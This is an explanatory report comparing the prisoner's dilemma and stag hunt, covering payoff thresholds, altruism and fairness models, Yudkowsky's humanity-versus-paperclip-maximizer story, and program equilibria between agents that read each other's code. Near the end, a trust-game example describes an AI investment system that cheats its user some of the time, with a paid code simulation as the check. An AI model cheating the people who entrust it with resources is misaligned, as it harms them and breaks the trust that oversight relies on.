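# The stag hunt and the true prisoner's dilemma: cooperation between agents that can read each other's source code

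## The two games, and what it means to play through a program

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are two-player games that philosophers and economists use to study cooperation. The players cannot consult each other, and they choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In both games, the players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If one player cooperates, the other does better by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma but by cooperating in the stag hunt.

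Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker gave it its name. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent is cooperating, since it helps the accomplice, and confessing is defecting.

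The stag hunt comes from a few lines in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Rousseau wrote that men hunting a deer all knew they had to stay at their posts, but if a hare passed within reach of one of them, he would go after it without scruple. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, points out that this leaves open what a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays, and whether two hunters might both chase the hare. Skyrms settles these points by assuming that nobody can take a deer alone, that a hunter's chance of a hare does not depend on what the others do, and that a share of the deer is worth more than a hare. David Hume's two men in a rowing boat are in the same position, because a man who rows alone gets nowhere and only tires himself.

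### The payoffs

In either game, a player gets R (the reward) when both players cooperate, T (the temptation) when only the other cooperates, P (the punishment) when neither does, and S (the sucker's payoff) when only she does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S, and a stag hunt if R > T, R > P and P > S. In the stag hunt, cooperating means hunting stag and defecting means hunting hare. In the table below, the first number in each pair is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

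| | Prisoner's dilemma: other cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma: other defects | Stag hunt: other hunts stag | Stag hunt: other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate / hunt stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect / hunt hare** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The prisoner's dilemma has T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. The stag hunt has R = 4, T = P = 3 and S = 0, the payoffs that both Skyrms and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy use.

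If the payoffs in the table are years in prison or pounds of meat, a player may also care about things the table leaves out, such as what happens to her partner. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a prisoner's dilemma "true" when the payoffs include everything the players care about. By analogy, a "true stag hunt" is a stag hunt whose payoffs are complete in the same way, though that phrase has no standard source.

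In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting strictly dominates cooperating, which means that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A defector gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the other defects. A player can see that defecting is better without knowing anything about her partner's payoffs or whether her partner is rational.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. A player who switches from it to cooperation drops from 2 to 0. Under mutual cooperation, either player can rise from 3 to 5 by defecting, and when only one player cooperates, that player can rise from 0 to 2 by defecting. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, since each would get 3 instead of 2. That change would be a Pareto improvement, meaning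 that it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, but neither player can bring it about alone.

The stag hunt has no dominant move. Hunting stag yields 4 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 if they hunt hare, while hunting hare yields 3 either way. The game has two pure equilibria, meaning ones in which each player picks a move without randomizing. In one, both hunt stag, and in the other, both hunt hare. There is also a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random with particular odds. Going from the hare equilibrium to the stag equilibrium is again a Pareto improvement, but this time neither player would then have a reason to switch moves.

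Some theorists think this makes the stag hunt the better model of cooperation in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore as objecting that a "problem of cooperation" with the payoffs of a true prisoner's dilemma would have no solution, because the cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium.

### How sure a hunter has to be

Suppose a hunter thinks that her partner will hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag then pays her pR + (1 − p)S on average, and hunting hare pays pT + (1 − p)P. Stag is the better choice when

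p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what she gains by joining a partner who hunts stag, times the chance that there is one to join. On the right is what she loses by waiting at her post alone, times the chance that she will be alone. The two sides are equal at

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the standard figures she stands to gain 1 and to lose 3, so p* = 3/4. She should hunt stag only if she thinks the probability that her partner will do so is above 3/4. This is also the third equilibrium, because if each player hunts stag with probability 3/4, neither has a reason to prefer one move to the other. In the case of Hume's rowers, suppose each man gains b by arriving and loses k by rowing. Then R = b − k, S = −k and T = P = 0, which gives p* = k/b. A man should row if he thinks the probability that the other will row is greater than k/b.

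The same calculation gives no threshold for the prisoner's dilemma, because R − T is negative and so the left side of the inequality can never exceed the right. The next table shows a player's average payoff from each move as her confidence grows.

| Chance that the other cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | Prisoner's dilemma: defect | Stag hunt: stag | Stag hunt: hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
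| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 2.25 | 4.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 9/10 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from defecting is exactly 2 higher than from cooperating, however confident a player is that the other will cooperate. The gap is constant only because of the numbers used here, but in every prisoner's dilemma defection has the higher expected payoff at every level of confidence. Trust therefore never makes cooperation the better choice, whereas in the stag hunt enough trust does.

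A hunter who has no idea what her partner will choose might treat both moves as equally likely. The move that does better on that assumption is called risk-dominant, a term from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Hare is risk-dominant when T + P > R + S, or equivalently when p* > 1/2. In the standard table, T + P is 6 and R + S is 4, so hare is risk-dominant. Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025), in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, use the "basin of attraction" of stag, which is the range of beliefs under which stag is the better choice. Its size is 1 − p*, or a quarter in the standard game.

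Hare is not risk-dominant in every stag hunt. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) uses R = 5 with the other payoffs unchanged, which lowers the threshold to 0.6. At R = 6 the threshold would be 1/2, and at R = 7 it would be 3/7, making stag risk-dominant. A hunter who knows anything about her partner should also use that instead of a fifty-fifty guess, which only represents ignorance. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021), in *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*, pooled eight earlier experiments with a new one and found that subjects hunted stag more often when stag was risk-dominant, though risk dominance left much of the variation unexplained.

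Under maximin, a more cautious rule, a player picks the move with the best worst case. In the standard game that move is hare, whose worst case is 3, compared with 0 for stag. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the rule suits the stag hunt, and the doubt seems right. Planning for the worst makes sense against an opponent who profits from one's losses, but a partner in this game may be happy to see the other do well.

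### Whether hare hunters get in each other's way

In the standard table T = P, so a hare hunter gets 3 whatever her partner does. Gill and colleagues give the example of two researchers, one strong in theory and the other in data, who can attempt a joint paper or write lesser papers alone. In their model, a solo paper is worth the same whether or not the colleague attempts the joint one.

If T > P, a hare is worth more to a hunter whose partner has gone after the stag. Skyrms explains this by competition, since a partner who is busy with the stag leaves more hares. If T is less than P, hunting hare goes better in company. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attaches these two explanations the other way round. But T is the payoff of somebody who hunts hare while the other hunts stag, so competition over hares has to push P below T.)

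| Version (R = 4, S = 0 throughout) | T | P | p* | What a hare hunter would like the other to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hares unaffected by company | 3 | 3 | 3/4 | Does not matter to her |
| Hare hunters compete | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | Hunt stag |
| Hare hunters help each other | 2 | 3 | 3/5 | Hunt hare |

All three versions have the same two pure equilibria, and in each a player needs some confidence that her partner will hunt stag before she does so herself. The last column matters once the players can talk, because a hunter who plans to take a hare and would rather not share the hares has a motive to tell her partner that she will hunt stag.

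Some definitions are narrower. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) requires R > T ≥ P > S, which leaves out the version in which hare hunters help each other. It also holds R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 while raising T from 1 to 5. By the formula above, p* is 1/3 when T = 1, 1/2 when T = 2 and 2/3 when T = 2.5, and it approaches 1 as T approaches 3. A player therefore needs more trust to justify cooperating as the temptation grows. When T is below 2, stag is risk-dominant, although the paper describes mutual defection as the risk-dominant equilibrium of the stag hunt in general. Once T passes 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust justifies cooperating.

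### Submitting a program

So far the players have picked their own moves. In a program game, each player instead writes and submits a computer program that picks the move. Each program takes the other's source code as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect". If one player submits A and the other submits B, the moves are A(B) and B(A), and the players get the payoffs the ordinary table gives for that pair.

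The programs have to finish running, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose program A's rule is to make the same move as program B, and B's rule is to make the opposite move from A. No pair of moves satisfies both rules, and if the programs tried to work out their moves by running each other, they could run forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests either admitting only programs that are certain to halt or counting a program that never halts as having made a default move, such as defecting.

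The idea goes back to the 1980s. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) credits Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard with early versions. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave it its present name and built it on an observation of John von Neumann's, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The simplest programs ignore the other file and always make the same move. In the prisoner's dilemma these are CooperateBot and DefectBot, and in the stag hunt always-stag and always-hare. Tennenholtz's example of a program that does use the file fits on one line:

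*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

If both players submit this program in the prisoner's dilemma, each copy finds a match and cooperates, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the remaining copy finds a different text and defects, so the player who changed gets at most 2. Neither player gains by changing alone. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

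The payoffs are unchanged, and defecting still gives a player more against any fixed move. But each player's move now depends on the text of the program the other submits. This helps only if the submission is final, so that a player can't switch to defecting afterward. A person who merely intends to cooperate with anyone who shares her intention can still defect when it is time to act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anybody would expect her not to.

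Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium, with each player submitting the program that always makes her equilibrium move. Two DefectBots are therefore still an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and two copies of always-hare are still an equilibrium of the stag hunt. Two copies of always-stag are also an equilibrium of the stag hunt, and they cooperate without reading each other's code.

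Readable code serves a different purpose in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, players are tempted to defect, so a program has to make defection unprofitable by responding to it. A hunter in the stag hunt already wants to hunt stag if her partner will, but she lacks a good enough reason to believe that her partner will. Tennenholtz's one-line program gives her some protection, because it hunts stag only when the other program is an exact copy of itself, and so never hunts stag alone. But it also hunts hare when her partner has submitted a program that always hunts stag, even though that partner would have cooperated.

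## A prisoner's dilemma between people who care about fairness

Two people can face the same table of prison sentences but play different games, depending on how each feels about the other. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* that the usual prison story misleads people for this reason. In his version, each prisoner faces a year in prison, and testifying takes a year off one's own sentence but adds two years to the accomplice's. The table gives the years each prisoner serves, so lower numbers are better.

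| | Accomplice stays silent | Accomplice testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Testify** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma for a prisoner who cares only about her own sentence, so teachers ask students to imagine that the prisoners are completely selfish. Yudkowsky doubts that people can do this on request, any more than jurors can reason as if they didn't know how events turned out. Most people have some sense of fairness, honor and sympathy, and would be uneasy about going free while an accomplice who kept quiet served three years.

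(D, C) denotes the outcome in which a player defects and the other cooperates, and the other three outcomes are written the same way. A selfish player ranks them (D, C) > (C, C) > (D, D) > (C, D). Yudkowsky suggests that a humane player may prefer (C, C) to (D, C). She may still prefer (C, C) to (D, D). She may also still prefer (D, D) to (C, D), because she doesn't want to serve three years for someone who betrayed her. Her payoffs then satisfy R > T, R > P and P > S. These three conditions define the stag hunt, though Yudkowsky doesn't mention it. A prisoner with these preferences wants to stay silent if her accomplice will and to testify otherwise.

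As Yudkowsky notes, what she should do then depends on whether the other player sees things the same way. Suppose she is humane, her accomplice is selfish, and each knows this about the other. He will testify, since that is better for him whatever she does. She can work this out, so she testifies too, and they serve two years each when they could have served one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma. Even a suspicion of selfishness can lead to the same outcome. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that her accomplice is selfish, she can't be more than two-thirds sure that he will stay silent.

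### Lives against paperclips

Yudkowsky creates a prisoner's dilemma that humane people would recognize as one by replacing the accomplice with something that gives them no reason for sympathy. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure (the name is unrelated to the payoff S). Humanity can make the substance only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, which cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe and can turn the substance into paperclips. The two sides have never dealt with each other and never will again. Just before the link between the dimensions collapses, each has one chance to seize extra substance for itself, but seizing it destroys some.

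| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity cooperates** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humanity defects** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

If the maximizer cooperates, humanity can save a further billion people by defecting, which would mean two fewer paperclips in another universe. Yudkowsky specifies that the maximizer feels no pleasure in paperclips and no pain at betrayal. Defecting against a cooperator therefore seems right as well as advantageous, and a sense of fairness no longer counts against it. The maximizer is just as indifferent to human deaths. Yet both sides prefer 2 billion lives and 2 paperclips to 1 billion lives and 1 paperclip. Several commenters concluded that humanity should defect. Yudkowsky replied to one that he had never said he would defect.

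The economist Robin Hanson objected, also in the comments, that the entries in a payoff table "are supposed to sum up everything you care about", including the other player's fate. He thought nearly every textbook gets this right and students misunderstand it anyway. Yudkowsky blamed the illustration, answering that telling students the numbers measure everything they care about does little good if the story makes them think of years or dollars. Hanson agreed that the new example made the point clearer, but said he would still start an introductory course with the prisoners, because beginners need something simple and vivid.

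They disagreed about teaching, since both took the payoffs to be complete. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) uses the theory of revealed preference to explain how economists can arrive at complete payoffs. In this theory, T > R means that a player would defect if he knew that the other player had already cooperated. Any sympathy he feels has already affected that choice. On this view, every prisoner's dilemma is a true one, and someone who would rather repay cooperation with cooperation isn't in one. Some philosophers deny that choices define preferences. They take a preference to be an overall judgment of which outcome is better, which a person can make without facing the choice. But that judgment also reflects everything the person cares about, so both views lead to the same conclusion about the humane prisoner.

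### How much caring it takes

Suppose each player adds to her own payoff a fraction a of the other's. At a = 1/2, for example, she would give up one unit if it brought the other player more than two. Her payoffs then become:

- R(1 + a) when both cooperate
- T + aS when only the other cooperates
- P(1 + a) when neither does
- S + aT when only she does.

For this to be a stag hunt, she has to prefer joining a cooperator to exploiting one, so R(1 + a) must exceed T + aS. She also has to prefer mutual defection to cooperating alone, so P(1 + a) must exceed S + aT. Rearranging the two conditions gives

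(T − R) / (R − S) < a < (P − S) / (T − P).

The left-hand fraction is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, divided by what the cooperator loses. The right-hand fraction is what a player gives up by cooperating with a defector, divided by what the defector gains. Whatever the other player does, a player who cares too little defects and one who cares too much cooperates. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* derives the same limits in different notation and calls the players between them conditional cooperators.

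With the payoffs 5, 3, 2 and 0, both fractions equal 2/3, so no value of a gives a stag hunt. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other does. She therefore prefers to defect if she counts the other's gain at less than 2/3 of her own, is indifferent at exactly 2/3, and prefers to cooperate above that. As this weight increases, the game changes directly from a prisoner's dilemma to one in which cooperating dominates.

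The same thing happens in Yudkowsky's prison story. Staying silent adds one year to a prisoner's own sentence and takes two off her accomplice's, whatever he does, so both limits are 1/2. A prisoner who gives his years more than half the weight of her own will stay silent even if she knows he has testified. But Yudkowsky's humane prisoner is supposed to prefer testifying in that case. Concern for the accomplice's sentence, at any fixed weight, can't give her the preferences Yudkowsky describes.

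A range of weights gives a stag hunt only if T − R is smaller than P − S, meaning that a player gains less by defecting against a cooperator than she loses by cooperating with a defector. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, the range runs from 1/4 to 2/3. At a = 1/2 the payoffs are R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 2.5, and a player should cooperate if she is more than 1/3 sure that the other will. At a = 0.3 she has to be about 85% sure. If T − R is larger than P − S, the weights between the two limits give a game in which each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

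A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay worked backwards from the complete payoffs to the prizes that would produce them. Suppose two people give their own winnings a weight of two-thirds and each other's a weight of one-third. For the complete payoffs to be 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, the defector would have to win 10 and the cooperator lose 5. People who care about each other can therefore be in a true prisoner's dilemma, though the prizes have to be more lopsided. If they give both sets of winnings equal weight, no prizes can create one, because each outcome is then worth the same to both players, and a prisoner's dilemma needs outcomes that one player likes much better than the other does.

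*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality* uses simulations to test whether concern for others can survive competition with selfishness. Players inherit their degree of concern, know each other's, and reproduce according to the original payoffs. With T = 5, cooperation evolved once R was above 4. Players with more concern for others also received more cooperation, because conditional cooperators withheld it from selfish partners. The result depends on players being able to tell how much their partners care.

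### Disliking an unfair result

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of caring that is closer to fairness. A person who ends up ahead loses some satisfaction in proportion to the gap, and so does a person who ends up behind, though the two weights can differ. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 2 and 0, R and P stay at 3 and 2 because both players get the same payoff. If b is the weight on being ahead, exploiting a cooperator is now worth 5 − 5b, which is less than 3 when b is above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector is worth at most 0, so defecting against a defector remains better however large b is. The game is therefore a stag hunt for every b above 0.4. In the prison story, b has to be above 1/3.

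This gives the preferences that Yudkowsky attributes to humane people, but it also makes being exploited worse. The next table shows how different kinds of caring change the game. The last column shows how confident she must be that the other player will cooperate before she will cooperate herself.

| Original T, R, P, S | What the player cares about | New T, R, P, S | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
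| 5, 3, 2, 0 | Her own payoff only | 5, 3, 2, 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 5, 3, 2, 0 | The other's payoff too, at weight 1/2 | 5, 4.5, 3, 2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 5, 3, 2, 0 | The other's payoff too, at weight 3/4 | 5, 5.25, 3.5, 3.75 | Cooperating dominates | None |
| 5, 3, 2, 0 | Inequality, at weight 0.6 in both directions | 2, 3, 2, −3 | Stag hunt | 5/6 |
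| 5, 4, 2, 0 | The other's payoff too, at weight 1/2 | 5, 6, 3, 2.5 | Stag hunt | 1/3 |

Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that the weight on being ahead is below 1. Under those assumptions, a player in the 5, 3, 2, 0 game should cooperate only if the probability that the other player will cooperate is more than 0.7. Hare is therefore still the risk-dominant choice for both, even though two fair-minded players would be glad to cooperate.

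Economists disagree about whether real people have payoffs like these. *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore, 2006) reports that slightly more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory. Some behavioral economists explain this by concern for others. Binmore accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, but he attributes most of the cooperation to the habit of following a norm from everyday life, where people meet again and can punish each other. For example, the anthropologist Jean Ensminger described a game about contributing to a common fund to her assistants among the Orma, an East African people. They recognized it at once as *harambee*, the village collections that pay for things like schools. Villagers punish people who don't contribute to a real *harambee*, but nobody punished non-contributors in the game.

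Binmore also points out that cooperation fades with experience. Two surveys of experiments on contributing to a common fund found that about 90% of subjects end up giving nothing. He takes this to show that they learn to maximize their money. But fair-minded players might also stop contributing, after meeting enough selfish partners to lose confidence in the next one. Binmore quotes a US tax commissioner who was explaining why the share of people who thought cheating acceptable had risen from 11% to 17% in five years. The commissioner said that honest taxpayers see others cheat and "over time, they feel like chumps". People who feel that way would have kept paying if everyone else had, which is how a stag hunter behaves.

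Binmore's other criticism is harder to answer. Fehr and Schmidt said they had estimated their weights from one bargaining game and used them to predict behavior in others. Binmore cites a rebuttal by Shaked, who pointed out that the first game's data only narrowed the weights to a range, so Fehr and Schmidt must have used other information to pick values within it. Binmore adds that no formula based only on the two players' winnings fits what people did in his own experiments with a two-stage version of that game. The model requires the figure of 0.4 for a stag hunt, but this is not evidence that real people care that much about fairness.

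### Sen's assurance game

The economist Amartya Sen drew a similar distinction for large groups in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen, 1967), a paper on how much a society should save for the future. He compared an "isolation paradox" with an "assurance problem". *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) describes both games. The isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the assurance problem, a person does best to cooperate if everybody else cooperates and to defect otherwise, so with two players it is the stag hunt.

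In Sen's version, assurance becomes much harder as the group grows. Suppose that eleven hunters get 4 each if all of them hunt stag, that a hare is worth 3, and that anyone who hunts stag gets nothing if another hunter leaves. Each hunter needs to be at least 75% sure that all ten others will stay. If the others decide independently, she has to be more than 97% sure of each one. If she is 90% sure of each, the chance that all ten stay is only about 35%.

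*The Schelling Choice is “Rabbit”, not “Stag”*, a post about group projects, adds that the same failure can hurt some members more than others. In its example, five hunters each spend 5 units of resources on a stag hunt, which fails if one of them leaves to catch a rabbit. The poorest hunter starts with 5 units and would be left with 0.6 if the hunt failed, too little even to go after a rabbit the next day. She may refuse to join although she wants the stag as much as anyone. The post recommends saying that such a person chose rabbit, and reserving the word "defecting" for cases like promising to pay the rent and then not paying it.

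As in the two-player games, trust in the others makes cooperating worthwhile only in the assurance problem. Hammond says that a utilitarian should want to turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem, and considers doing so by changing what people care about. In a large population, caring about how many people follow a rule may not be enough, because one person's compliance hardly changes the number. Hammond therefore supposes that people's payoffs jump when compliance becomes universal. Alternatively, people might get a "warm glow" from their own cooperation.

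Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, made the comparison part of an account of morality in which people can rank sets of preferences as more or less moral. Two people with the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma would do better, even by those preferences, if both acted as though they were in an assurance game. But if one of them did so, the other would do better still by defecting, a temptation she would not have if her real preferences were those of an assurance game.

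### A stag hunt without goodwill

Humanity and the paperclip maximizer can be in a true stag hunt while caring nothing for each other's goals. So a stag hunt doesn't have to be a prisoner's dilemma between players who are nice enough, though the examples so far might suggest that. In an example constructed for this report, the link between the dimensions is closing again. If both sides hold it open, enough of the substance comes through to save 3 billion people and make 3 paperclips. Either side can instead let go and grab a loose sample, which is enough to save 2 billion people or make 2 paperclips, whatever the other side does. A side that holds the link open alone gets nothing.

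| | Maximizer holds | Maximizer grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity holds** | 3 billion lives, 3 paperclips | 0 lives, 2 paperclips |
| **Humanity grabs** | 2 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips |

These payoffs include everything each side cares about, since humanity doesn't value the paperclips and the maximizer doesn't value the lives. Each side has R = 3, T = P = 2 and S = 0. Both prefer the top left outcome, and neither gains by grabbing when the other holds. Even so, humanity should hold the link open only if it is more than 2/3 sure that the maximizer will too. If the chance is 1/2, holding saves 1.5 billion people on average, while grabbing saves 2 billion for certain.

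The figure of 2/3 assumes that the third billion lives matter to humanity half as much as the first two billion together. If they mattered only a quarter as much, humanity would have to be 80% sure. In Yudkowsky's prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better as long as humanity prefers more lives to fewer, however much it values each additional billion.

Goodwill would help in a stag hunt, but it wouldn't remove the need for trust. If each of the standard hunters, with R = 4, T = P = 3 and S = 0, values the other's dinner as much as her own, the confidence she needs that her partner will hunt stag falls from 3/4 to 3/8. It never falls to zero, however much she cares, because a hunter who waits for the stag alone does her partner no good either. Equal concern removes the conflict in a prisoner's dilemma, but two stag hunters who agree about the value of every outcome can still both hunt hare because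 neither is sure of the other.

### Can anyone solve a prisoner's dilemma?

Binmore and Robert Sugden argue that rational players can't cooperate in a true prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium. In their view, if two rational people do cooperate, they must be playing some other game, such as a stag hunt or a game they expect to repeat. Binmore compares looking for a rational way to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma to asking why strong swimmers drown when their feet are in concrete.

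Binmore doesn't deny that the players would do better if they cared more about each other, but they would then have different payoffs and so be playing a different game. He also doesn't regard the stag hunt as solved merely because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. He says that people who trust others are irrational only if they have no good reason to.

The best answer to the criticism comes from asking what kind of agent somebody should design to do well against a variety of likely opponents, rather than which move a player should make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this approach with the philosopher Peter Danielson and, earlier, with J. V. Howard. The designer can still have the preferences of a true prisoner's dilemma, so that she would rather get 5 than 3, but she is now playing a program game.

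Binmore could correctly reply that this is another game too. But people who try to solve a prisoner's dilemma usually want to know how players with those preferences could get the cooperative outcome, not to claim that cooperation is the best reply in the original game. They are willing to change what the players can do or find out. In Yudkowsky's example, such changes are the only option, because neither side will ever come to care about what the other wants.

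## Players who move in turn, or who can only make promises

Suppose one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. The easiest way to solve such a game is to work backwards, finding the second player's best reply to each move and then which move leaves the first player better off.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, the second player defects whatever the first player did, because defecting is dominant. The first player can therefore get 0 by cooperating or 2 by defecting, so she defects too. Hume describes two farmers in this position in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. One farmer's corn is ripe today, his neighbor's will be ripe tomorrow, and each needs help with the harvest. The neighbor would have to help first. He expects nothing in return once the other man's corn is in, so he doesn't help, and both lose their crops.

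In the stag hunt, the second player does best by copying the first. The first player therefore gets 4 by hunting stag or 3 by taking a hare, so she hunts stag.

| First player's move | Prisoner's dilemma: best reply | First player gets | Stag hunt: best reply | First player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate / hunt stag** | Defect | 0 | Hunt stag | 4 |
| **Defect / hunt hare** | Defect | 2 | Hunt hare | 3 |

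The first hunter still takes a risk. With these payoffs, she has to be more than 3/4 sure that her partner will follow her, just as she did when they moved together. But it is now much easier to be that sure. When they moved together, she had to wonder whether he trusted her, and whether he thought she trusted him. Now he can see her at her post, so she only has to wonder whether he will take the larger of two payoffs.

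Some people might hesitate to rely on a partner's rationality. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009) describes a game in which one player can take a safe 10 or try for 11. If she tries for 11, she gets it only if her partner makes the move that always earns him 1 more, and otherwise she gets nothing. A rational partner would make that move, but she should still take the safe 10 unless she is more than 10/11 sure that he is rational. Ellingsen and Östling expect that many people would take the 10.

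### When only one program can read the other

Reading code can put programs in the same position as players who move in turn. Suppose one player's program receives the other's source code, but the other's program receives nothing. A program without any input always makes the same move, unless it randomizes. The player whose program receives nothing is therefore choosing between CooperateBot and DefectBot, or between always-stag and always-hare, and the other program reads her choice before it moves.

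The reader has to submit his program before he knows what it will face, so the program must specify a reply for each case. He has four programs to choose from, and the table shows what each would earn him.

| Reader's program | Prisoner's dilemma: meets CooperateBot | Prisoner's dilemma: meets DefectBot | Stag hunt: meets always-stag | Stag hunt: meets always-hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the other's move | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
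| Always cooperate / hunt stag | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Always defect / hunt hare | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Do the opposite | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, the reader can do no better than copy the other player's move, whether she hunts stag or hare. If the player who can't read expects to be copied, she submits always-stag and they get 4 each. It is still an equilibrium for both to submit always-hare, because copying and always-hare both earn the reader 3 against a hare hunter. But the reader has no good reason to submit always-hare, since it never beats copying and does worse if the other player hunts stag.

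In the prisoner's dilemma, the reader does best by defecting against both opponents. The other player would submit CooperateBot if she knew that the reader's program would copy her, since she would get 3 instead of 2. But she can't see his program, and if she submits CooperateBot, he would do better to submit DefectBot and get 5. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium outcome. A program that rewards cooperation helps its author only if the other side can respond to it, as Tennenholtz's programs do by reading each other.

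### Paying to look

Reading a program, or running it to see what it does, may use resources. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some of her payoff to simulate the other. The simulation reveals the exact move he will make, even if he randomizes, and she then makes her best reply. He can't tell whether she has simulated him.

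Their main example is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 and can let an AI system from a company called Bobble invest it. If Bobble is honest, the investment makes $50,000, which they split. If Bobble cheats, it takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects it to cheat, so she keeps her money in the bank. Bobble then shares some of the system's code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to find out whether the system will cheat.

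Alice may still expect Bobble to cheat and walk away without testing, which is an equilibrium. But there is now another equilibrium, in which Bobble cheats 7% of the time and Alice pays for the test with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble without testing. Trusting without testing earns her 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 on average. Testing earns her 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is also $16,250. Bobble gets $25,000 if it is honest. If it cheats, it has a one-in-six chance of $150,000, which also averages $25,000. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and both do better than if Alice had walked away.

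Making the test cheaper wouldn't lead Alice to test more often. The chance that she tests has to be just high enough to make Bobble indifferent between honesty and cheating, and the price of the test doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. Instead, Bobble would cheat less often. If the test cost $1,000, Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that, if simulating the other player reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in every "generalized trust game", apart from some games with ties. In these games, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could commit to a move first. Neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt is such a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect with or without the commitment. In the stag hunt,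 commitment leads both players to hunt stag, which is already an equilibrium of the original game.

A player in the prisoner's dilemma should never give up any payoff to look at what her partner will do, because she will defect either way. In the stag hunt, looking can be worthwhile. Suppose that looking lowers her payoff by c and that her partner will hunt stag with probability p. With the standard payoffs, she earns an average of 4p by hunting stag without looking, 3 by hunting hare, and 3 + p − c by looking first. Looking is best when p is above c and below 1 − c/3. If c is 0.3, she should look when she thinks the chance that he will hunt stag is between 30% and 90%. If she couldn't look, she would hunt hare at any chance below 75%.

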